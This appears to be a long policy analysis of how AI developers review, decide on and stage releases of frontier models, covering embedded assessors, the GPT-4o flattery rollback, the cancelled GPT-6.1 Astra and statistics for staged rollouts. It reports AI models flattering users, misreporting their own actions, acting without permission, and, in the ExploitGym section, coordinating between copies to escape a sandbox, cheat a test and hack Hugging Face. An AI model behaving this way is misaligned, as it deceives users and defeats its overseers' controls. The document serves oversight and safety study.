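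Anthropic has a serious reason for redacting the evidence. If the evidence explains how to speed up AI research, publishing it could increase the risk METR was measuring. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. A second reviewer with the same access could check that judgement without revealing the evidence to competitors.

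### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. That month GovAI, a research organisation, published a design for such arrangements, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper argues that risk increasingly depends on how a company uses its models internally, which outsiders cannot see by testing a finished product. It recommends continuous assessment, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating disputes.

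OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks more like contract work than assessment.

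The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see models' raw reasoning, transcripts of past training runs and safety case documents, but OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce can complain to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI's safety work for the board of its foundation, and will give the committee its full findings. It will also publish a record of which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

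Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found a serious fault in a model awaiting release, OpenAI and the committee would hear of it, but Transluce could not tell the public before the launch.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could speak freely only to pre-approved employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees tell reviewers what the reviewers are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that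 assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Whether employees will talk also depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, warning that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They give only their own side of the dispute, but a reviewer who relies on interviews should take seriously the possibility that employees are afraid to speak openly.

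The programme was in dispute within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. A written scope listing the models, data and stages of training would have made it easier to tell who is right.

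### Reviewers who depend on the developer

A developer that chooses its reviewers can choose lenient ones, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be mild. METR and Transluce refuse payment, though they accept free computing. That removes one incentive to be lenient, but they still need the developer's permission to see anything. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. But the policy automatically requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that keep readers from judging its conclusions. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the Trust requests one, and that review may be private. Until November, Anthropic did not consider the threshold met, so any earlier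 review that the Trust had not requested was more than the policy required.

Giving reviewers enough time before a launch is harder. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, while METR's deeper assessment took eleven weeks. METR did not publish its verdict on the models of 15 July until 5 November, 16 weeks later. A verdict that late can improve the next argument but can't affect a launch. Apollo, by contrast, had three days with Astra before its release. Embedded assessors could shorten the delay because they would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board considers a report, and may later require this. OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, which makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a flaw in the company's reasoning.

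The third objection is that whoever writes a safety case wants it to succeed. A developer with a finished model starts from the conclusion and looks for evidence to support it, and a well-written case may persuade readers without being sound. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future rules, which would give companies even more reason to write persuasively. OpenAI's dissenting report is one remedy. Another is to give reviewers the calculation as well as the prose, so that they can substitute their own figure for the weakest step. In the example above, a reviewer who thought the tests understated harm by a factor of three would get 1,560 incidents a month and reject the claim.

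### Commitments to the White House

OpenAI says its embedded assessors fulfill commitments it made to the United States government under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger promise.

Koch (2026) argued in October in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals at OpenAI showed the danger of leaving companies to supervise themselves. Embedded assessors address part of this concern, but OpenAI chose them and decides how much they can see.

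## Decide when the evidence conflicts

A developer can complete every step so far and still have conflicting results. OpenAI faced this twice and made opposite decisions. In April 2025 it released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and had to withdraw it. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than the model it already sold.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably increased the flattery, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

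The automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. But some of OpenAI's specialists in model behaviour, who had spent time talking to the model, said it felt slightly off. They did not mention flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for either. It considered holding the update back on the specialists' word alone, but released it because the trial users liked it.

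| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | It completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff see that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change its system instructions to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It publishes a detailed account of the mistake |

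In that account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measurements. It described hands-on testing as a way to catch problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. But it had set the testers' doubts aside because the user trial looked good, so the hands-on testing could not make up for what the trial missed.

The trial was also poor evidence about this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

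When results conflict, a decision-maker can ask how likely each result would be if the model had the fault, and how likely if it did not. Suppose that 5% of updates flatter users too much. (These figures are invented.) Tests that do not measure flattery come out the same either way, so they leave the odds unchanged. Trial users like 80% of the flattering updates and 60% of the others. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flattering updates and 20% of the others. If the results are otherwise independent, the odds that an update with good tests, happy users and uneasy testers is too flattering are

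(5 ÷ 95) × (80 ÷ 60) × (60 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.21,

which is a probability of about 17%. Two good results and one vague doubt have more than tripled the risk, and the users' approval has contributed to the increase.

OpenAI promised to block launches over deception, invented facts, unreliability or problems with personality, even when the evidence was only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and a user trial looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, improve its user trials, and sometimes let volunteers comment on an early version. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These promises address the failure directly, but OpenAI still decides which impressions are serious enough to block a launch.

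### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two areas and not reliable enough to release. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the two findings came from separate evaluations.

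A model that oversteps and also misreports what it did is worse than one with either fault alone, because the user may never learn that it overstepped. The overstepping may also be hard to separate from what made the model useful. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Jain said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

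News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. Associated Press called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought a later launch was still possible. Zeff's account is closest to describing a cancellation, since it has OpenAI intending to work on the safety of future, more capable models instead. A developer should say whether it is delaying a model or cancelling it. If it is delaying the model, it should be able to list what the model must do before release.

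The experts quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision, but not how OpenAI had reached it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix its cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and asked for enforceable, government-led rules.

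Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the question, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is of limited help because every current model sometimes does things its user did not authorise. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, for example, which sometimes made unauthorised transactions in the company's tests. The decision therefore depended on how much worse the new model was. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released by then did not show how likely the new model was to cause harm.

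### Why OpenAI decided differently

A drop in a test score is easier to act on than an impression. Staff can repeat the test, compare the new model with the old one and show the result to someone who has never used either. In April 2025, the people who wanted to launch had numbers to support them, unlike the people with doubts.

However, OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it had predicted from replays that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5.

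The rules had also changed, because OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o case to let evidence of deception block a launch. Dishonesty mattered under the Preparedness Framework too. For models with dangerous cyber abilities, the framework asks for safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions, but the framework lists lying to the user as evidence against this. OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so it would have found this argument harder to make for a more capable and less honest successor.

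Public pressure was much stronger in 2026. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The Associated Press reports that in the week before the cancellation, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the cancellation. Another incident would have been unusually damaging at that point, and a cancellation was likely to win praise. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure, even if its stated reasons were sincere.

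Users had little to lose from waiting in either case, so that does not explain the difference. If OpenAI had held back the GPT-4o update, people would have kept the version they were already using. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, which Gangwar notes had come out the week before.

### Judging a decision by its result

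A reviewer should judge the release of the GPT-4o update and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra by what the company knew, or could easily have found out, when it made each decision. The update went badly and Astra never reached the public, but that isn't enough to conclude that the release was a mistake and the cancellation was right, because the result of a decision doesn't reliably show how carefully it was made.

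By that standard, releasing the GPT-4o update still looks like a mistake, and it would even if the update had turned out to be harmless. Experienced testers had a doubt that nobody had investigated, and a delay of a few days to investigate it would have done users little harm. The main counterargument is that testers' doubts look more convincing in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble. If they had doubts about most updates, their doubt about this one was only weak evidence of a problem.

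Because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can observe how it would have behaved in use. It might have caused a serious incident in its first week, or annoyed a few more users than its predecessor while saving many others hours of work. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by having the model replay past tasks and publishing its predicted rates of misbehaviour beside those for GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders could then judge how strict the company had been, though they would have no actual rates for the cancelled model to check the predictions against.

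### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Conflicting evidence leaves more room for judgement, so it matters more who makes the decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final word within the group. The leadership can also decide without the group, which can't block a decision by refusing to finish its review. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

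This arrangement makes one person clearly accountable, but the advisers' jobs depend on the person they advise. In this process, only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it can do so only if it hears about a dispute in time. Under OpenAI's newer rules for large training runs, the head of safety alone can stop a run. Applying the same rule to releases would give the head of safety a veto that the framework does not provide.

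The advisory group would probably not have reviewed the GPT-4o update. The framework applies to a new model or update only if it could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover, and a change of personality would not normally qualify. A developer therefore also needs a decision process for ordinary behaviour, with a named person who can stop a launch.

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both have to agree, the officer can prevent a release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision that relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models. For other decisions, the division of power depends more on the officer's independence from the chief executive.

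Formal rights also have little effect without staff to prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. OpenAI's decision rules may also change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

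### Making objections count

OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations or about how the company applies it. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels. These rights are useful, but a tester who thinks a model feels wrong is not accusing anyone of breaking a rule. That tester needs a way to make the decision-maker respond before the launch. A developer could use the following procedure:

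1. Before testing starts, name a few experienced testers who can each put a release on hold.
2. Ask any tester who objects to write down what they saw, attach examples, and say what evidence would change their mind.
3. Delay the release for a fixed period, such as five working days, while someone else investigates the objection with a new test.
4. Have the decision-maker answer in writing. If they release the model over the objection, they send the objection and their answer to the board first.

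The time limit addresses OpenAI's worry about a filibuster, because one person can delay a release but not block it indefinitely. The decision-maker can still release the model, but has to give a reason that others can check later.

Under this procedure, a GPT-4o tester who felt that something was off would have had to attach conversations, and someone reading them might have noticed the flattery. OpenAI's researchers who study emotional reliance could then have helped build a quick test. The procedure might still have failed, because some testers were thinking about tone and style, and the new test could have measured the wrong thing.

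Testers also need to believe that they can object safely. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed said their former colleagues were afraid to speak openly. If testers are afraid, they will raise few objections, and the developer may mistake their silence for agreement. Testers could record their view of every model before discussing it with anyone, so that giving a negative opinion is routine and does not look like defiance.

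Once a developer announces a launch date, objections to the release can threaten the schedule. The developer can reduce this pressure by setting the date only after it has approved the model, or by giving customers a range of dates until then. It can also plan public events so that they do not depend on one product. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra even though, according to Gangwar, it could have announced the model at its developer conference, which took place the day after news of the cancellation. Developers therefore do not always release a model to meet a deadline. Even so, the person who decides on the release should not earn a bonus or promotion for launching on time.

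### Less time for testing

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had about six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week to test the o3 model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

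OpenAI gives a fuller defence in the version of the Preparedness Framework it published a few days later. It argues that developers can now improve models more often with less new training, so they need automated tests that can keep up and occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still work. This is a reasonable answer for known dangers. A computer can run thousands of conversations in parallel, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much automated testing took place.

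The answer is weaker for problems that nobody has thought of. OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update nine days after it published that framework. The update had done well in automated tests, but people talking to it had noticed something wrong. Outside testers also still get little time, as Apollo did with GPT-6 Astra.

A decision-maker can ask when testers found each new kind of problem. If they were still finding new kinds on the last day, they probably stopped too early, however long the test lasted. If they found nothing new in the second half of the test, a longer one would be less likely to change the decision.

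Frequent releases can help safety because the developer and its customers lose less by skipping a model when the next one is only a few weeks away. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that a developer on a fast schedule can still cancel a release. But each release may look too minor to justify a delay, and OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that no launch is small.

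### The cost of false alarms

Testers' impressions will often be wrong. A new model can feel strange just because people are used to the old one, and testers who know they are looking for faults may find some that users would never notice. In the earlier invented example, 5 of every 100 updates are too flattering. Testers object to 3 of those 5 and to 19 of the other 95, so 19 of their 22 objections are false alarms.

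If each objection delays an update by a week, the developer loses 22 weeks for every 3 bad updates it could stop, or about 7 weeks for each. The procedure is worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more harm than making users wait 7 weeks for an ordinary improvement. If the investigation finds the fault in only 2 of the 3 bad updates, the figure rises to 11 weeks. For an update that changes a chatbot's personality, either delay seems worthwhile, because many people use these systems for personal advice and the old version still works. Delay would do much more harm if defenders urgently needed the model to repair important computer systems.

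A developer could require two testers to object before it delays a release. If they judge independently, both would object to about 2 of the 5 bad updates and 4 of the 95 others. The delay falls to about 3 weeks for each bad update stopped, but the developer misses 3 of the 5 bad updates instead of 2. Testers who share an office and similar tastes will not be fully independent, so requiring a second objection would remove fewer false alarms than these figures suggest.

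Better records would help more than a stricter rule. The developer can have testers compare the old and new models without telling them which is which, and record every objection and what the investigation found. After a few dozen releases, the developer would know which testers' doubts tend to be right, and about which kinds of fault. Until then, it has little basis for dismissing a tester's unease or for cancelling a model because of that unease alone.

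## Widen access in stages, starting inside the company

After deciding to go ahead with a model, a developer still has to choose how fast to widen access. In a staged release, it widens access in steps and makes a new decision at each one. The first steps come well before the launch, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it or using it in-house.

### Harm before the public has access

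METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger the public without ever going on sale. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it in secret, and a model working as an agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Safety policies at the time concentrated on tests just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but a test that comes after months of internal use can't prevent harm done during those months.

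METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, but also to test for dangerous abilities no later than before wide internal use. It asked them to monitor what their models do inside the company and to disclose how they make these decisions. It added that training a model is harder to undo than using it. A company can stop using a model at any time, but someone could steal the weights for as long as they exist.

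Much of this was still a prediction in January 2025. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's models did serious harm outside the company during a test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. To see their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards in its products and relied on isolation instead. Each model worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer with no direct internet access. The models could reach one internal service, from which they installed software. OpenAI assumed that they could not escape the sandbox through this service and that models working on separate tasks could not communicate.

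Both assumptions were wrong. Copies of the models used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They were trying to cheat on the test, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into its systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, they had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

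A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, so tests before a public launch would not have covered it. This supports METR's argument. But METR's minimum, testing for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during such a test. A developer therefore needs conditions for starting a dangerous test as well as for ending one.

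Hugging Face's security team and AI agents were the first to detect the intrusion. They stopped it, and the company announced the incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own systems on 19 July, and staff connected the two events on 20 July. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of what happened inside OpenAI, but Hugging Face had caught the break-in several days earlier.

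### The signals that OpenAI missed

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not recognise the board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
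| 5 July | After the software service failed, responders found that something had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service and closed the known holes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

The models were back on the internet on 8 July.

The June decision probably looks worse now than it did then. Hacking tests normally produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff can learn little from an alarm unless they have agreed beforehand on the test's limits. If they had agreed to stop any run in which a model touched something outside its assigned target, the on-call staff would have known what to do.

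The July restart is harder to defend. Staff knew by then that something in the test environment had taken over an internal service. They repaired the service, then restarted cybersecurity tests without addressing the behaviour that had led to the takeover. Restarting a test after an incident widens a model's access again, so it deserves the same care as a release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

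Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis. However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

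That account also describes the test as part of the problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round their restrictions. A developer can reduce the pressure to do so by removing broken tasks and rewarding a model that reports it cannot finish.

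OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and software from its products made models over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. Both results are encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so the results show less about how the monitoring would handle a different kind of failure. They also show that the test combined very capable models with unusually weak protection. Testers may have to switch off a model's refusals to measure its ability to attack, but they can leave the monitoring on.

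Axios reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed similar failures, in which their models had hacked real systems during tests. An independent testing company had misconfigured its systems, which let Meta's model onto the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Giving a model to outside testers is therefore a stage of release, and the developer should check the testers' security first. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the partners who ran its riskier tests.

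### Internal use as a release decision

After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause applied to reinforcement learning on the models OpenAI planned to release, while smaller-scale training and tests continued. The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

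OpenAI also now sends the most serious alerts immediately to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the test continued because nobody had decided to stop it. The new default will interrupt some harmless research, but a pause of a few hours does far less harm than another break-in.

OpenAI added two conditions on internal use of GPT-6 Astra. Staff could use the model only after it passed alignment tests, and OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available in the company as a coding agent. These steps made internal use a conditional decision, as METR had recommended. However, OpenAI's description of them doesn't give the pass mark or the length of the restricted period, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

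An internal release reaches fewer people than a public one, but each failure can do more damage. A company's own agents may have access to its source code, research data and the systems that train the next model. A developer should therefore limit both what an internal agent can access and how many employees can use it. It makes sense to keep new models away from the software that monitors them until they have a long record of good behaviour.

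Staff can also find faults that the tests missed, as they did with OpenAI's long-task model. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* praised the company for pausing internal use of the model and describing the failures in detail. But it objected to relying on monitoring to catch a model that keeps working around its instructions. The objection is reasonable, because a monitor can only limit the damage. If the same kind of failure returns after staff have fixed individual cases, the developer should retrain the model before giving it to anyone else.

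Internal use also gets less outside scrutiny. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI used it only internally. A developer can partly make up for this by recording the conditions and results of each internal release and who approved it, as it would for a public release.

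### A lesson from drug trials

A 2006 drug trial in London showed how much the timing of stages matters. Doctors gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. The dose was 1/500 of one that had seemed safe in monkeys. Each man had a violent immune reaction within about 90 minutes of his dose, and all six suffered organ failure but survived. European guidance now advises researchers to give a risky new drug to one person first and wait before treating the next.

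The doctors had spaced out the doses, but the interval was much shorter than the time the drug took to cause harm. OpenAI made a similar mistake with the GPT-4o update when it completed the rollout on a Friday and saw the problem on Sunday. Each stage should last long enough for harm to appear, for people to report it, and then for staff to investigate.

At each stage, the developer also has to decide who gets access and which functions they can use. It is better to widen only one of these at a time. If the developer admits new customers and lets the model spend money in the same week, and the failure rate then rises, the developer won't know which change was responsible.

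Finally, before each stage begins, the developer should write down what result would permit the next one. "No major problems" is a poor condition, because a stage with few users and nobody counting failures will nearly always meet it.

### How large each stage has to be

By the rule of three, a stage needs about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, assuming monitoring catches every case.

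A developer may also want to know whether a familiar failure has become more common. Suppose the old model failed 10 times in 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants to notice if the new one fails 20 times. The count in any stage varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of its expected value. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the alarm level should be 1.645 standard deviations above the count expected at the old rate, *p*₀. For a 90% chance of catching the doubling, it should be 1.282 standard deviations below the count expected at the new rate, *p*₁:

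*np*₀ + 1.645√(*np*₀) = *np*₁ − 1.282√(*np*₁).

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = [(1.645√*p*₀ + 1.282√*p*₁) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]² ≈ 120,000.

In 120,000 conversations, the developer should expect 12 failures at the old rate and 24 if the rate has doubled, so it could stop the rollout if it sees 18 or more. This rule has a 6% chance of a false alarm and a 91% chance of catching the doubling, assuming the developer already knows the old rate accurately. If it has to measure both models side by side, each needs about 260,000 conversations.

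Larger increases in the failure rate take far fewer conversations to detect. A tenfold rise, from 10 to 100 failures per 100,000 conversations, shows up in about 4,000 conversations, while a rise from 10 to 15 takes about 410,000. This is a good reason to start small. If the new model fails ten times as often, it will cause about 4 failures in the first 4,000 conversations and 120 in the first 120,000, but 50,000 in the first week of a full release with 50 million conversations.

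The same formula applies to agents' tasks. In OpenAI's replay of internal coding work, its monitor raised about 63 serious flags per 100,000 tasks for Astra. A developer would need about 19,000 tasks to notice a doubling of that rate in real use. A company whose engineers run a few thousand tasks a day could collect that many in about a week.

These figures are minimums, because conversations with the same user are not independent. Suppose each user has 20 conversations and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05. The variance of the count then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the stage needs almost twice as many conversations. Admitting new users therefore helps more than waiting for existing users to return.

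The rule of three also suggests how far to widen access after a stage without failures. If *n* conversations produced none, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. A next stage *k* times as large should then cause at most about

*kn* × 3 ÷ *n* = 3*k* failures.

A developer that could tolerate 30 failures of this kind can therefore widen access tenfold. If no such failures appear at any stage, it can go from 30,000 conversations to 30 million in three steps. This works only if the new users resemble the earlier ones, so the increase should be less than tenfold when access moves from staff to the public.

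An example plan, for a model whose predecessor had 10 serious failures per 100,000 conversations, might look like this:

| Who gets access | Functions | Minimum time | Result that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | All, in isolation and with monitoring on | Until the tests are complete | The model passes its alignment tests and never leaves its assigned target |
| 50 trained staff | No access to live systems | 1 week | At most 1 serious failure in 4,000 conversations |
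| All staff | Ordinary work tools | 2 weeks | At most 17 in 120,000 |
| Selected customers | Ordinary product functions | 4 weeks | At most 17 in 120,000, and no new kind of serious harm |
| 1% of the public | Ordinary product functions | 4 weeks | The same, and no case of the gravest failure in 300,000 |
| Everyone | Ordinary functions, with the riskiest kept for verified users | No limit | A separate decision for each risky function |

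Staff can end a stage early if the results are bad, but should never shorten one because the results are good. A bad model will sometimes do well for the first few days by chance, and a team that checks every morning and moves to the next stage at the first good count will tend to do so when the results look better than the model really is.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used several of these methods with Astra, its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It told the White House before delaying the model in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the delay could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

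On 3 September, OpenAI first gave access to GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Customers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and developers who build on OpenAI's models would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also included Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services in this second group.

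OpenAI restricted the most dangerous functions separately. It first allowed a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend this to a wider group of defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of a security flaw with its ordinary safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts that it considered risky.

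These limits let OpenAI offer Astra's other abilities without giving every customer a tool for attacks, but they depend on safeguards that people will try to break. On a set of prompts designed to get past its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further protections behind the model's refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of attacks that would succeed in the product.

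The interruptions OpenAI had warned of could affect even long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the developer interface stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing their own security weaknesses. Starting with strict safeguards and relaxing them later still seems right, because customers can complain about blocked tasks, while an attacker who gets useful help won't report it.

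The monitoring also has gaps. It runs alongside the model's work instead of approving each action beforehand, so the model can do harm before the monitor stops it. OpenAI doesn't apply it in one of its interfaces for developers, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests in another interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation. An AI company should count failures separately for each interface, because a good record in ChatGPT may depend on protection that customers using other interfaces lack.

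OpenAI's staging by user looks weaker than its staging by function. It announced when the second group would get access before the first had produced any results. A few days can be enough to collect 120,000 conversations from large organisations, but not to see harm that builds up slowly. OpenAI could have made the dates conditional by publishing the failure rate at which it would stop. However, Astra had already been through restricted and then wider internal use, and OpenAI based its new external monitoring on what it learned from that use.

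### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the whole of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing. OpenAI was less restrictive with Astra, offering most of its functions to all paying customers within days.

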